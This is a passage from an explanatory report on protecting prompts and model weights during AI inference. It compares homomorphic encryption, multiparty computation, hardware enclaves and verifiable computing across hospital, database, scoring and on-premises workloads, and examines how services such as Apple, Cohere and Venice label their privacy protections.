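| AEGIS (Gong and colleagues) | BERT-Base, 2,048 tokens | Four A100s | 5,036.1 s |

The doctor's five-line summary might have 100 tokens. At the speeds in the table, generating it would take nearly an hour on the eight RTX 4090s or 2.7 hours with Cachemir, and neither figure includes the time to encrypt the whole letter.

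### Splitting the work between parties

Homomorphic encryption needs so much bootstrapping largely because of nonlinear functions such as softmax and SiLU. Hybrid systems compute those functions with *secure multiparty computation* (MPC), in which several parties calculate together on data that none of them can read alone.

In the simplest version, a device splits each number into two random-looking *shares*. To share the number 3, it could give 80 to one party and 23 to the other. Their sum is 103, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 100. The parties can add two shared numbers without communicating, because each party adds its own shares.

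Multiplication takes more work. Suppose the parties want to multiply *x* = 3 by *y* = 4. Beforehand, they need shares of two random numbers, say *a* = 5 and *b* = 2, and of their product, *c* = 10. They reveal *x* − *a* = −2 and *y* − *b* = 2 to each other, which tells them nothing about *x* or *y* as long as they use *a* and *b* only once. Then

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b) = 10 − 4 + 10 − 4 = 12

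Each party can calculate its share of this result. But every multiplication and every comparison requires the parties to exchange messages, and running a language model involves enormous numbers of both.

*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between the user's device and the server. The server multiplies by the weight matrices under CKKS, adds a random mask to the encrypted result and sends it to the device. The device decrypts the masked result and keeps it as its share, while the server keeps a share that cancels the mask. The two sides use their shares to calculate softmax, normalisation and GELU together, then return to CKKS for the next matrix. This avoids bootstrapping.

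EncFormer sent about a thirtieth as much data during the MPC steps as BOLT, an earlier hybrid, and its latency was 9.8 times lower on average. On BERT-Base it was also 1.9 to 3.5 times faster than two systems that use only homomorphic encryption and run on the same underlying software. Hybrids may not keep that lead over purely homomorphic systems. Jayashankar and colleagues point out that BOLT needed 91 seconds for 128 tokens even on a local network, while Cerium ran the same workload entirely under homomorphic encryption in 28.3 seconds on one B200 and 8.8 seconds on eight. A hybrid also requires the doctor's device to stay online and keep computing throughout the run, and a hospital's internet connection is slower than a local network.

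Concrete ML, software from the encryption company Zama, uses a simpler split: the server runs the linear layers on encrypted data, and the user's machine runs attention and the activation functions. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the two exchange about 18 MB per token, or 5.4 GB for a 300-token answer. The user's machine receives the inputs and outputs of each linear layer, so a user could in principle collect enough of them to work out the weights, which EncFormer's masks prevent.

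Other systems split the data into shares held by several servers. *PUMA* (2023) ran LLaMA-7B this way in five minutes, well before anyone had run a model of that size under homomorphic encryption alone. Cachemir's and FESC's reviews of earlier work both class PUMA as a three-party system. The letter stays private only if the servers don't collude, because servers that pool enough shares can reconstruct it. A hospital would need to find companies with no common owner, preferably in different countries, and the doctor's device can't detect collusion afterwards.

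Client–server hybrids don't need that assumption about outside companies, since the user is one of the two parties. Both sides must still follow the protocol, and the random numbers they prepare in advance must come from a safe source.

*FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) handles long documents by replacing the transformer with Mamba-2, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. A 12-layer model processed 2,048 tokens in 77.3 minutes on one A100 and 36 minutes on four, compared with 84 minutes for BERT-Base on four A100s. However, the method requires a different model, fine-tuned for the purpose, and the tests covered document-level predictions, not written summaries.

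### What the server can still see and change

None of these systems proves that the right model ran. Encrypted inference takes so much computation that a dishonest provider has a strong reason to run a smaller model.

Secret test prompts offer some protection. If the model's weights are public, a hospital can calculate the right answers in plaintext, then mix encrypted tests with real requests of the same length. The server can't tell them apart by reading them. If the provider cheated on one request in ten at random, 20 tests would catch it about 88% of the time, but they wouldn't reliably catch a provider that cheated only one particular hospital on one day.

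In THEMIS, Cerium and Cachemir, the server also holds the model's weights in plaintext. This may not matter to a company that runs its own model on its own machines, but one that rents machines from a cloud provider would need another protection, such as an enclave, to keep its weights from the provider.

The server's operator can still see the timing of each request and the lengths of the prompt and answer. Padding would hide the lengths, but extending a 100-token summary to a standard 300 tokens would add more than five hours at Cachemir's speed.

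### When a decrypted result reveals the key

CKKS has a weakness of its own. In the toy scheme, the ciphertext (123, 163) encrypts the digit 3, and CKKS would decrypt it to 3.02, noise included. If the user sends 3.02 back to the server, the server can write

163 − 123s = 302 (mod 1000)

This gives 123*s* = 861, so *s* = 7. The server has used the shared result to remove the noise that protected the secret. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio described this attack in 2021 and recovered keys from widely used CKKS software.

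A doctor who keeps the decrypted result private is safe from this attack. Sharing a written summary is much less dangerous than sharing the numbers behind it, because turning them into words discards nearly all the noise. The risk is greater when a model produces a number, such as a patient's chance of readmission, and the hospital reports it to many decimal places and the provider can match it to the ciphertext. The usual defence is to add enough fresh random noise before sharing to mask the original noise. Rounding helps, but a value close to a rounding boundary can still leak information.

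An active attacker may not need the number. A malicious server could alter a ciphertext slightly and watch whether the device reports an error or resends the request. Each reaction can reveal a little about the noise. The letter's secrecy and the answer's accuracy therefore both depend on the assumption that the server is honest but curious. A device that automatically retries failed requests could weaken both.

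### Proving which model ran

*Verifiable computing* addresses the integrity problem. The model owner publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The server runs the model and produces a proof that this output came from this input and the committed weights. Allen and colleagues note that checking such a proof typically takes much less computation than running the model again.

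A *zero-knowledge* proof also keeps the weights secret. Allen and colleagues warn that people in the blockchain industry often use "ZK" for proofs that are short but not zero-knowledge, so a buyer should ask what a given proof hides.

Producing the proof takes the most computation, because the server has to express every step of the model as equations over whole numbers. In 2024, zkLLM took up to 15 minutes on a GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, although the proof was smaller than 200 kB. Newer systems may well be faster. A provider can also prove only a random sample of its answers, which catches routine cheating with much less computation.

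In this arrangement the server reads the letter in plaintext, so the proof provides integrity but not confidentiality. To get both from cryptography alone, the server would have to prove that it carried out the homomorphic computation correctly. Generating that proof would add work to a computation that is already thousands of times slower than normal, making it impractical for a model the size of Llama 3 8B.

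### Where homomorphic encryption is already in use

Phones already use homomorphic encryption for much simpler jobs. Suppose a phone wants the second entry in a server's table, which contains 4, 2 and 9, without revealing which entry it wants. It encrypts the list [0, 1, 0] and sends it. The server multiplies each encrypted number by the matching entry and adds the results:

4 × Enc(0) + 2 × Enc(1) + 9 × Enc(0) = Enc(2)

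The phone decrypts the answer, 2. The server used every entry in the table, so its computation doesn't reveal which one the phone chose. Cryptographers call this *private information retrieval*.

Apple introduced this kind of lookup in iOS 18 in 2024 for Live Caller ID Lookup, which lets an iPhone identify a caller through a service without revealing the caller's number to it. The Photos app uses a related method to recognise landmarks. The phone turns part of a picture into a list of numbers and encrypts the list. The server then compares the encrypted list with known landmarks and returns encrypted scores. Microsoft's Edge browser uses homomorphic encryption to check saved passwords against lists of leaked ones.

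These lookups need very few multiplications in a row, so the server never has to bootstrap. Apple's two features also use BFV, an exact scheme that rounds away the noise during decryption, so they avoid the CKKS problem with shared results.

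## Choosing a protection for a workload

Homomorphic encryption is fast enough for identifying a caller, but generating a five-line summary under it takes hours, so no single method suits every workload. A buyer can usually narrow the choice by listing what the workload needs and ruling out the methods that can't provide it.

### What to settle before comparing products

The first decision is whether the data has to leave at all. ANSSI considers current enclaves less secure in general than running the same software locally. Apple says it prioritises on-device processing and uses encrypted lookups for information held only on a server. A hospital can run a smaller model on its own server, or remove details the task doesn't need before sending the data. Deleting the patient's name from a letter may not help much if the letter describes a disease that only two people in the region have.

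If the data must leave, the buyer has to name the adversary. ANSSI lists four: another customer on the same machine, an administrator of the host, someone with physical access to the server, and the chip maker or someone in its supply chain. It expects ordinary virtual machines to be adequate against another customer, with an enclave as an extra layer. An enclave is the only hardware protection on sale against an administrator, but ANSSI doesn't think it will stop one who mounts a targeted, active attack. Vendors exclude the last two adversaries from their promises. "The cloud provider" is too vague an answer because an enclave works much better against a technician who browses whatever is readable than against a company that wants one patient's file.

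The next step is to identify what must stay secret and for how long. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* (2024), UK government guidance on privacy technologies, separates *input privacy* (protecting raw data during processing) from *output privacy* (protecting what comes out). Enclaves and homomorphic encryption mainly provide input privacy. Neither prevents a summary or score from revealing private information to the person who receives it.

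Data that must stay secret for decades needs encryption that will remain secure that long, because an attacker can record an encrypted request now and decrypt it once the encryption can be broken. An attestation signature only has to resist forgery until the device has sent the request. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to TDX but has given no date. Homomorphic encryption carries the same risk of later decryption, since the operator already has the ciphertext.

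The buyer should also decide whether the result must be provably correct, and set limits on delay and cost in seconds and dollars. Here are plausible answers for four workloads:

| | Hospital letter | Database lookup | Overnight scoring | Weights on a customer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Cloud administrators, outside criminals | The database's operator | The company that runs the classifier | The customer |
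| Secret | The letter and its summary | Which record the user wants | The records and scores, perhaps the classifier | The weights |
| For how long | The patient's lifetime | Years | The patients' lifetimes | Until a better model makes them worthless |
| Proof of correctness | Evidence of the right model; the doctor checks the summary | Yes, the record must be genuine | Spot checks are enough | The customer may want evidence of the right model |
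| Time limit | Seconds | About a second | Eight hours | Seconds |

### Whether trust in hardware is enough

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) call enclaves "the only pragmatic solution" for protecting language models while they run. They reject homomorphic encryption because it can be 10,000 times slower and doesn't protect integrity, and they say multiparty computation has similar practical problems. Watermarks and similar changes to a model can help detect theft but don't hide prompts. In their tests, confidential mode on an H100 reduced throughput by 4–8%.

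Popa, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded an enclave company, compared the two approaches in *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* (2024). Popa wrote that both are efficient for simple computations, so the choice should depend on security and ease of deployment, but that hardware was "the practical choice" for complex work such as training advanced models. At the time, enclaves slowed many workloads by between 20% and a factor of two, while training even a moderate-sized image classifier with cryptographic computing could take years.

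Both approaches have since become faster. Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 1–3% for well-configured enclaves, and an encrypted pass through an 8-billion-parameter model now takes about a minute and a half. Popa's division still holds for written answers, which take seconds in an enclave and hours under encryption. But buyers can now realistically choose either approach for some small text classifiers.

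The known attacks have changed more than the costs. Popa argued that an attacker would have to break into the cloud and then break the enclave, and that clouds typically patch enclave flaws quickly. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues have since built a $159 device, described in *DDRop* (2026), that lets someone who controls the host's software and has had brief physical access to the server forge attestations on Intel TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch is feasible, and that Intel and AMD again consider the attack out of scope. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD SEV-SNP in which a malicious host uses software alone to read an enclave's memory or forge its attestation.

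These results support ANSSI's position that anyone who fears a hostile provider should choose a different provider or use their own hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might get physical access, including data-centre technicians, people who tamper with parts in transit, and officials who can legally compel access.

Popa and ANSSI agree more than they seem to. Popa's two-layer argument assumes that the cloud provider is well-intentioned, and ANSSI tells users to choose a provider they trust and then turn on the enclave as an additional defence. The main disagreement is with those who use an enclave to keep the provider from accessing the data, as Germany's digital health agency, gematik, does by requiring enclaves for electronic patient records.

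ANSSI has the stronger argument. Chrapek and colleagues are right that enclaves are the best option for running a large model on someone else's machine, but even the best option may be too weak for some data. If a single leak would be disastrous and the provider could plausibly be responsible for it, the data shouldn't go to that provider.

### The hospital letter

The time limit rules out homomorphic encryption, because even a 100-token summary would take an hour or more. A proof of which model ran wouldn't keep the letter secret. That leaves an enclave or a model on the hospital's own equipment.

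The hospital should test the local option first. It could give a few hundred old letters to a model small enough for one GPU and count the missed allergies and wrong doses. If the small model does about as well as the cloud model, the hospital can keep its letters on its own server. It then has to secure and maintain that server itself, which a small clinic may do worse than a large cloud company.

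If the task needs the large model, an enclave is a reasonable defence against the adversaries in the table. The doctor's device should check the attestation and accept only processors known to be in the provider's buildings, and the measured software should include a tokenizer that hides its lookups. If the hospital also counts the provider, or a government that can give the provider orders, as an adversary, the enclave is no longer an adequate defence and the hospital needs a different host.

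ANSSI advises users to treat a provider's own "confidential service" like an ordinary one. This is good advice for any product that gives the hospital no evidence to check. But ANSSI's warning that users can never meaningfully attest such a service is too sweeping, because Apple's Private Cloud Compute lets a device check a shared service before sending anything.

### A private lookup in a large database

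Suppose a doctor wants to look up a rare disease without revealing which one. If the database is small and seldom changes, the doctor's device can download all of it, and the server learns nothing about the query. Otherwise, homomorphic encryption is a better fit here than in the other three cases, because the server only has to multiply and add.

The server is slow mainly because it has to read the whole database for each query. AltoPIR, the system in Kim's *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (2026), answers many users' queries in one pass through the database. It uses the matrix units built into recent Intel server processors, which multiply single bytes very quickly. Each encrypted number has four bytes, so AltoPIR splits it into single bytes. For example, 258 is 2 + 1 × 256. Multiplying both parts by a database byte of 3 gives 6 and 3, which recombine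 as 6 + 3 × 256 = 774.

On databases of 1 GB to 64 GB, AltoPIR handled 24 to 50 times as many queries per second as the fastest earlier system Kim tested, without a GPU. Much of the gain depends on having many simultaneous users, so a hospital with its own private server would benefit less.

Query size can also be a problem, because the device sends one encrypted number per record. A 1 GB database of 32 KB records requires 128 KB per query, plus keys. At the same record size, a 64 GB database would require 8 MB.

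Apple limits the computation in its landmark search by dividing the database into shards and having the phone specify the relevant one. That choice reveals something about the photo, so the phone sends fake queries along with the real ones, through another company's relay that hides the phone's address. Apple sets ε at 0.8 and δ at one in a million. By the differential privacy formula given earlier, the queries the server sees can be at most about 2.2 times as likely with a given piece of the user's data as without it, apart from δ.

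Checking that the answer is correct takes little extra work here. If the database's publisher signs each record together with its name, the phone can decrypt the result and check that it is the genuine entry for that disease. The signature should also cover a date so that the phone can detect an old version, though the server can still refuse to answer.

An enclave could do the same job, probably faster, if its software hid which records it read. But the user would then have to trust the hardware, and there's little reason to do so when homomorphic encryption already meets the time limit.

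### Scoring records overnight

Say a hospital has 10,000 patient records with 200 measurements each, and a company has a classifier that predicts which patients will be readmitted. The simplest such classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results. The hospital can put the first measurement of every patient in one CKKS ciphertext, the second in another, and so on. The server then multiplies each of the 200 ciphertexts by its weight and adds the results, without rotations or bootstrapping.

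With a ring degree of 65,536 and a 150-bit modulus, which is enough for one multiplication, each ciphertext takes about 2.5 MB. The whole upload is roughly 490 MB, which takes about 40 seconds at 100 Mbit/s, and the job would finish long before morning.

However, this arrangement doesn't keep the classifier secret. It has 200 weights and perhaps one constant, so the hospital can recover all of them by solving simultaneous equations with the scores of about 201 patients. The company might as well give the hospital the classifier to run locally. Homomorphic encryption makes more sense when the classifier is too complicated to recover from its scores and its owner won't release it.

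Complicated classifiers take much longer. Chrapek and colleagues cite encrypted image classifiers that need minutes per image. At five minutes each, one machine would process 96 images in eight hours, and 10,000 would take 35 days. For short clinical notes, the BERT-Base timings by Gong and colleagues imply about 150 notes a night on four A100s. Processing several records at once can improve these figures, but the buyer should repeat the calculation with the real classifier before signing a contract. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, notes in *Homomorphic encryption (HE)* that more limited schemes have less overhead but support fewer operations. Such schemes may suit a classifier with only a few layers.

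To check whether the classifier has been switched, the hospital can encrypt some of last month's records again, resubmit them, and compare the new scores with the old ones. It should keep the exact scores to itself, because sharing decrypted CKKS results can help an attacker recover the secret key.

If the job can't finish overnight, an enclave is the fallback. A small classifier may not need a GPU, in which case there is no GPU attestation or encrypted link to go wrong. Chrapek and colleagues ran whole language models in Intel's processor enclaves and lost less than 10% of throughput on a single processor, so a small classifier should be manageable.

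### Proprietary weights on a customer's machines

In this case the customer is the operator. A bank might insist on running a model in its own building so its data never leaves, while the model's owner wants to stop the bank from copying the weights.

Homomorphic encryption could in principle hide the weights, but the bank would need the owner's key to read each answer, and the model would be far too slow. An enclave meets the time limit. The owner sends encrypted weights and releases the key only to software that passes attestation.

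The bank has the server in its basement, so it can take as long as it likes to attack it. If it forges an attestation, the owner's key service will send it the key. It could also attack the GPU. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that hardware probing or a firmware bypass can recover plaintext weights from GPU memory even in confidential mode, and proposes scrambling the weights' layout in that memory. This makes a stolen memory dump harder, but not impossible, to use.

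Losing model weights is also unusually damaging. An attacker who extracts them once has the whole model permanently, even if the key is later revoked, whereas a one-day breach of the letter service exposes that day's letters. Chrapek and colleagues put training costs at tens of millions of dollars, so even an attack requiring months of expert work could be worthwhile.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks confidential computing for components such as weights fourth in importance. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to tie a model to hardware. The first follows RAND's 2024 recommendation to decrypt weights only inside a verified enclave. In the second, the owner distributes the weights as files that work correctly only on matching hardware. The third builds the weights into the chip itself, as the company Taalas does. This leaves no ordinary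 file to copy, but the customer still has the weights in physical form, and updating them probably means buying a new chip.

The owner of a valuable model should therefore keep the weights on machines that it guards, or that a third party guards for both sides. The bank can send its data to an enclave there, but it then accepts the same physical risk that the owner refused. If neither will accept that risk, the best compromise is probably a smaller model that the owner is willing to risk losing. An enclave in the bank's basement is still useful against the bank's junior staff and outside thieves, provided the owner trusts the bank itself.

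The enclave's connection to the key service is encrypted, so the bank can't see whether its own data is leaving over that connection. The bank should block every other outside connection and have someone inspect the measured code.

### Combining methods

Many services look up documents before the model answers, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). *GoldenRetriever* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does the lookup under CKKS. The user's device turns the question into a list of numbers and encrypts it. A retrieval server compares the encrypted list with every document and calculates an encrypted mask, close to 1 for a relevant document and 0 for the rest. The server multiplies each document's tokens by the mask, which turns the irrelevant ones into zeros, and sends all the masked documents to the server that runs the language model.

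CKKS makes this harder because its results are approximate. If the mask is 0.98 instead of 1, token number 50,000 becomes 49,000, which is a different word. Gao and colleagues pass the mask through a polynomial that pushes values towards 0 or 1:

f(x) = 35x⁴ − 84x⁵ + 70x⁶ − 20x⁷

This turns 0.98 into about 0.999995. The token comes out as 49,999.7 and rounds to the right number.

The retrieval server never learns the question or which documents matched. But the language-model server holds the secret key, decrypts the documents and works on plaintext. If one company runs both servers, the encryption protects the question from nobody. Putting the language model in an enclave improves this, as long as the key exists only inside the enclave:

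| Data | At the retrieval server | At the language model | Combined protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Ciphertext | Plaintext in an enclave | The enclave's |
| Which documents matched | Ciphertext | Plaintext in an enclave | The enclave's |
| The document collection | Plaintext | Matching documents only, in an enclave | None against the retrieval server's operator |
| The answer | Never present | Plaintext in an enclave | The enclave's |

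Each piece of data is only as safe as it is at the least protected stage that handles it. Someone who breaks the enclave gets the question, even if it was encrypted during retrieval. Combining homomorphic retrieval with an enclave is still better than using an ordinary retrieval server, but running the entire process in enclaves is simpler and gives the question similar protection. Chrapek and colleagues did this with processor enclaves, including for the document database, with about 7% overhead. Homomorphic retrieval is worth the extra work mainly when another company owns the documents and won't run an enclave, or when most lookups never go on to the model.

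A buyer can better protect the weakest stage by running it on their own hardware. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, describes designs that search in an untrusted cloud but decrypt the documents and generate the answer locally. If the user's device also holds the only key, the question never appears in plaintext on anyone else's machine. However, the device then needs its own model that is good enough for the task.

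The same rule applies to *SpliTEE*, which pairs an enclave with an ordinary GPU and uses differential privacy to protect the data sent to the GPU. The prompt is safe only if the enclave stays secure and the noise is sufficient, so the second method gives an attacker another way to reach the prompt.

Splitting a secret across several enclaves has the opposite effect, because no single enclave holds the whole secret and breaking one isn't enough. The messaging app Signal's key recovery system does this by combining secure multiparty computation with different makes of enclave on three clouds. This works for a short key because the calculation is small, but a language model split the same way would be as slow as other multiparty systems.

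## Telling the user which protection a request had

A hospital can pay for an enclave and still not know whether a particular letter went to one. Many AI services use several methods, choose between them automatically, and advertise them all with one sentence about privacy. The argument for telling users about each request separately has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One service often handles requests in different ways.
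2. Users can't see which way the service chose.
3. The people and companies a user has to trust depend on that choice.
4. So a single claim about the whole service is false for some requests, or so vague that it tells users nothing.

The proposed remedy is to put a *label* beside each answer, a short statement of which protection the request had. Apple's AI features are a good test of the argument because Apple has published a lot about them and outsiders have examined the software.

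### One menu, several destinations

Dittmar and colleagues recorded which features in macOS 15.4 used PCC, Apple's AI cloud. In the Writing Tools menu, "Proofread" and "Rewrite" ran on the Mac itself, but "Summarize", "Create Key Points" and "Make Table" sent text to PCC. A doctor using this menu would have kept the discharge letter on the Mac by choosing "Proofread" but sent it to a data centre by choosing "Summarize".

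Apple has added destinations since then. The Google Cloud servers it announced in June 2026 are for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use. An Apple privacy notice dated 14 September 2026 describes further routes, including encrypted lookups, web searches and optional Extensions that pass requests to other models.

| Where the request goes | Example | Whom the user has to trust to keep it secret |
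|---|---|---|
| The user's device | Proofreading | Apple, which makes the device and its software |
| PCC in Apple's data centres | Summarising a letter | Apple, as chip maker, software author and operator |
| PCC in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning | Apple for the software, Intel and NVIDIA for the hardware, Google for its security chip and the building |
| Encrypted lookup | Finding a ready-made emoji that matches a phrase | The encryption and Apple's software on the device |
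| Extension | Asking an outside company's model | That company |

The premises about different handling and different trust both hold for Apple. A hospital that trusts Apple but has a dispute with Google would care about the difference between the second and third rows, even though Apple calls both PCC.

Protection varies within other services too. Leo, the AI assistant in Brave's browser, can run in the cloud or, as NVIDIA's *Brave New World* explains, on the user's own PC. The AI company Cohere sells its Model Vault, a dedicated copy of its models for one customer, in Standard and Encrypted versions. The customer chooses the version when creating the vault, and so at least knows which one it bought.

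Users can't rely on memorising where each feature runs, because that can change. Dittmar and colleagues found that image generation ran on the Mac in macOS 15.4, but Apple's September notice gives it as an example of a task sent to PCC. Even specialists can mix up where a feature runs. Dittmar and colleagues write that turning on Apple's AI sends all of a user's emails to PCC for summarising, but their table lists the Mail app's automatic summaries as local.

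### What an Apple user can find out

A background program on the device decides whether a request goes to PCC. Dittmar and colleagues found that this decision is "not communicated to the user" and that no setting restricts Apple's AI to local models. In July 2026, after their work, Apple added a popup for one route, requests that send data to Google, as Christoffel reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026). *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (MacDailyNews, 2026) adds that the popup asks for consent before sending the data, in both iOS 26 and iOS 27.

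The popup rightly asks for permission before a request is sent, but that permission doesn't give the user a record of where each request went. If a doctor agrees once and the popup doesn't return, the doctor won't know which of the next month's summaries went to Google. The popup also doesn't help a user tell local processing from processing in Apple's own data centres.

Apple lets users export a report of their requests. On a Mac, the user opens the privacy settings, chooses to record the last 15 minutes or the last seven days, and later saves Apple_Intelligence_Report.json. According to Apple's September notice, the report covers requests that PCC processed, including those from an Apple Watch, and requests to Extensions. AppleInsider's *How to read the Apple Intelligence Report in iOS 18.1* found that each entry started with a time and an identifier, and could include the text of the request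 and details of the software components involved. AppleInsider called the report "extremely user unfriendly", partly because people can't read much of the file.

Few people seem to have found any entries in the Apple Intelligence privacy report. Heise's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* describes an early 2025 poll of 9to5Mac readers in which only 15% of respondents found any. One of heise's editorial devices produced a 59-byte file with empty lists of PCC requests and model requests. In *Our Apple Intelligence privacy reports are empty*, Lovejoy, who ran the poll, thought that people were either not using the features much or using ones that run on the device. Heise also suggested a bug as a possible cause.

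The poll can't settle this, since its readers chose whether to take part and some may have misread the file. Lovejoy's explanation fits the later findings of Dittmar and colleagues fairly well, because someone who only proofreads and rewrites would never contact PCC. But a user can't tell from an empty file whether the letter stayed on the device. Apple warns in its macOS 27 guide that the report may be empty if the Mac has sent nothing to PCC since the user last changed the recording period. The September notice adds that recent requests may be missing if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled. Neither document promises that an entry will show whether Apple's or Google's data centre handled the request.

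An Apple user can learn about the Google route in advance and look up many cloud requests afterwards, with some effort. It is therefore too strong to say that Apple's users can't see which way the service chose. But there is no indication beside the summary itself, when the doctor is deciding whether to paste in the next letter.

### Where a single claim goes wrong

If a company says that all requests stay on its own servers and some go elsewhere, the claim is false whether or not users can tell. It does harm because users can't see where their requests go, so they can't correct the claim for themselves.

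Apple's macOS 27 guide, for example, says PCC processes a request's data "on Apple silicon servers", meaning servers with Apple's own chips. That is true only if Macs never use the Google servers, and the June announcement contains no such exception. Apple probably wrote the sentence when it was accurate and didn't update it.

News coverage can be out of date about who houses the servers. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* reported in September 2026 that complex requests go to "Apple's Private Cloud Compute". It mentions that Apple built the models with Google, but not that Google also houses some of the servers.

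Whether a claim is true can also change from month to month. Apple said in June that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. The announcement does not list which protections would arrive late. Two letters sent by the same route, one in June and one in September, may therefore have had different protection under the same name. The September notice does not mention Google's data centres, so users can't tell from it whether the work is finished. A useful label would include a date and a software version.

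This argument has a gap, because a company can make one true and informative claim about its whole service by describing the weakest protection that any request receives. For example, it could say "Every request runs at least in an enclave that your device has checked", and a service that met that standard could do without labels for most purposes. Apple couldn't make this claim without exceptions, because Extensions and web searches can take data outside PCC. The more a service's best and worst protections differ, the less users learn from a statement of the minimum. For Leo or Apple, the minimum would be close to "another company may be able to read this", which is useless to someone whose request never left their laptop.

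### "Encrypted" and "private"

Almost every online service can truthfully call a request encrypted, because TLS encrypts it in transit. Users can't tell from that word whether the request is protected while the model runs.

The headline of a September 2026 VentureBeat article, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), greatly overstates the protection the article describes. Taken literally, it refers to homomorphic encryption. The article describes the Encrypted version of the vault as an enclave that joins a confidential virtual machine, on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, to NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Manoj Govindassamy, a director at Cohere, told Kerner that the system decrypts data only where the protected processors have to work on it. The hardware encrypts main memory during inference, but the inference itself runs on decrypted data.

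A buyer who believed the headline could conclude that someone with access to the server's memory slots would get nothing useful, which is true of homomorphic encryption but not of TDX or SEV-SNP.

Cohere's pages vary in accuracy. The *Encrypted Vault Overview* says that prompts and answers are "never exposed in plaintext" and that everything "stays encrypted end to end" inside the enclave. A careful reader may take "exposed" to mean exposed to outsiders, but the second phrase is wrong because the model works on plaintext there. The *Confidential Computing Primer* says that data outside the processor is always ciphertext. Whether that is true for a GPU depends on its model and on what counts as "the processor", because the H100 keeps plaintext in the memory beside its cores. The *Security Model* is much more accurate. It says that the prompt is inside the enclave during processing and that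 requests are decrypted there, and it lists the hardware, firmware and attestation service that the customer has to trust.

That page also says that side channels and physical attacks remain possible. Its examples of physical attacks, power analysis and invasive probing of chips, sound like they require a specialist laboratory. The warning should also mention attacks on memory wiring, which are much cheaper.

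"Private" is even less precise. Venice, a service that offers many models through one interface, uses "Private" for a mode in which a contract forbids keeping the prompt after the answer is complete. The model still runs on an ordinary server that handles the prompt in plaintext. Brave uses "Verifiably Private" for a model in an enclave, where a hardware barrier protects the prompt. A doctor who learned the word from one service would misunderstand it on the other.

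### "End-to-end encrypted" and the Zoom case

In 2020 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, settled a case with the video-call company Zoom over its use of the phrase "end-to-end encryption". The agency defines the phrase as a method that lets only the sender and recipients read the content, so that even the company running the platform cannot. It alleged that Zoom had advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption" since at least 2016 while holding keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings, and that part of the encryption was weaker than advertised. According to the complaint, these claims gave users a false sense of security, especially those discussing their health or money.

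A lesser-known part of the complaint is closer to the problem with labels. Zoom told some customers that it stored their meeting recordings encrypted as soon as a meeting ended. The FTC alleged that some recordings first sat unencrypted on Zoom's servers for up to 60 days. If so, Zoom's statement was true of many recordings but false for those, even though they were encrypted eventually.

The settlement forbids Zoom from misrepresenting its privacy and security practices and requires an outside assessment every two years. Once such an order is final, each violation could cost up to $43,280, at the rate then in force. The case is a limited precedent because Zoom settled the allegations without a court ruling on them, two of the five commissioners dissented, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that injured customers received no remedy. The case also does not decide whether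 an AI service may call a connection to an enclave end-to-end encrypted.

Whether a request is end-to-end encrypted depends on what counts as an end. With homomorphic encryption, it clearly is, because only the doctor's device has the key. With an enclave, the provider has to treat the enclave as the recipient. Cohere and Venice both do, and they have a reasonable argument that the user is writing to the model, which is in the enclave. Cohere also says that the enclave generates its own keys and never shares them with the company, whereas the FTC alleged that Zoom held the keys to its users' meetings.

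Most people know the phrase "end-to-end encrypted" from messaging apps, where messages are decrypted on a friend's phone and the company's machines hold only ciphertext. An enclave runs on a machine belonging to the company or its cloud provider, and it holds the text in readable form. "Encrypted all the way to the enclave" is short and doesn't imply that the company's machines hold only ciphertext.

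### "Even we cannot see it"

When Apple introduced PCC in 2024, it required that user data never be available to Apple staff, "not even during active processing". To judge a statement that "we" cannot read a request, a user needs to know who "we" are and what would have to fail for the request to be exposed. Apple ran PCC's original servers, so "we" covered the operator. Google controls the building that houses the Google servers, so a doctor can't conclude that Google is unable to read a letter just because Apple is. A provider should therefore name every operator.

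The phrase is also false for some enclave services. Venice says in its English developer guide that a request to a model in an enclave "still reaches the Venice API as plaintext" unless the user's software has encrypted it for the enclave. Without that encryption, the enclave protects the prompt from the company hosting the model, but Venice could read it on the way. In the Arabic version, Venice describes the data as protected from the host system, including Venice's own infrastructure. Perhaps Venice corrected one version and not the other. An Arabic-speaking developer could promise patients that Venice can't read their prompts, which contradicts the English guide.

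"We cannot read this" is too strong, given the attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP. "The hardware is designed to stop us reading this" is accurate, and it gives users a reason to ask how well the design works.

### Services that already label requests

Venice's *Privacy* sorts its models into four modes and explains who can see the prompt in each:

| Venice's name | What it means | Who could read the letter in normal operation |
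|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Venice hides the user's identity from the model's provider | Venice while relaying it, and the provider |
| Private | A contract forbids keeping the prompt | Venice while relaying it, and whoever runs the model |
| TEE | The model runs in an enclave | Venice while relaying it |
| E2EE | The user's software encrypts the prompt for a verified enclave | Nobody outside the enclave, if it holds |

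Venice's approach is a good start because each mode's description is short and software can look up a model's mode before sending anything. But Venice presents the modes as steps of increasing protection, even though the lower steps protect different things. For example, hiding the doctor's identity from the provider does little to protect a patient who is named in the letter.

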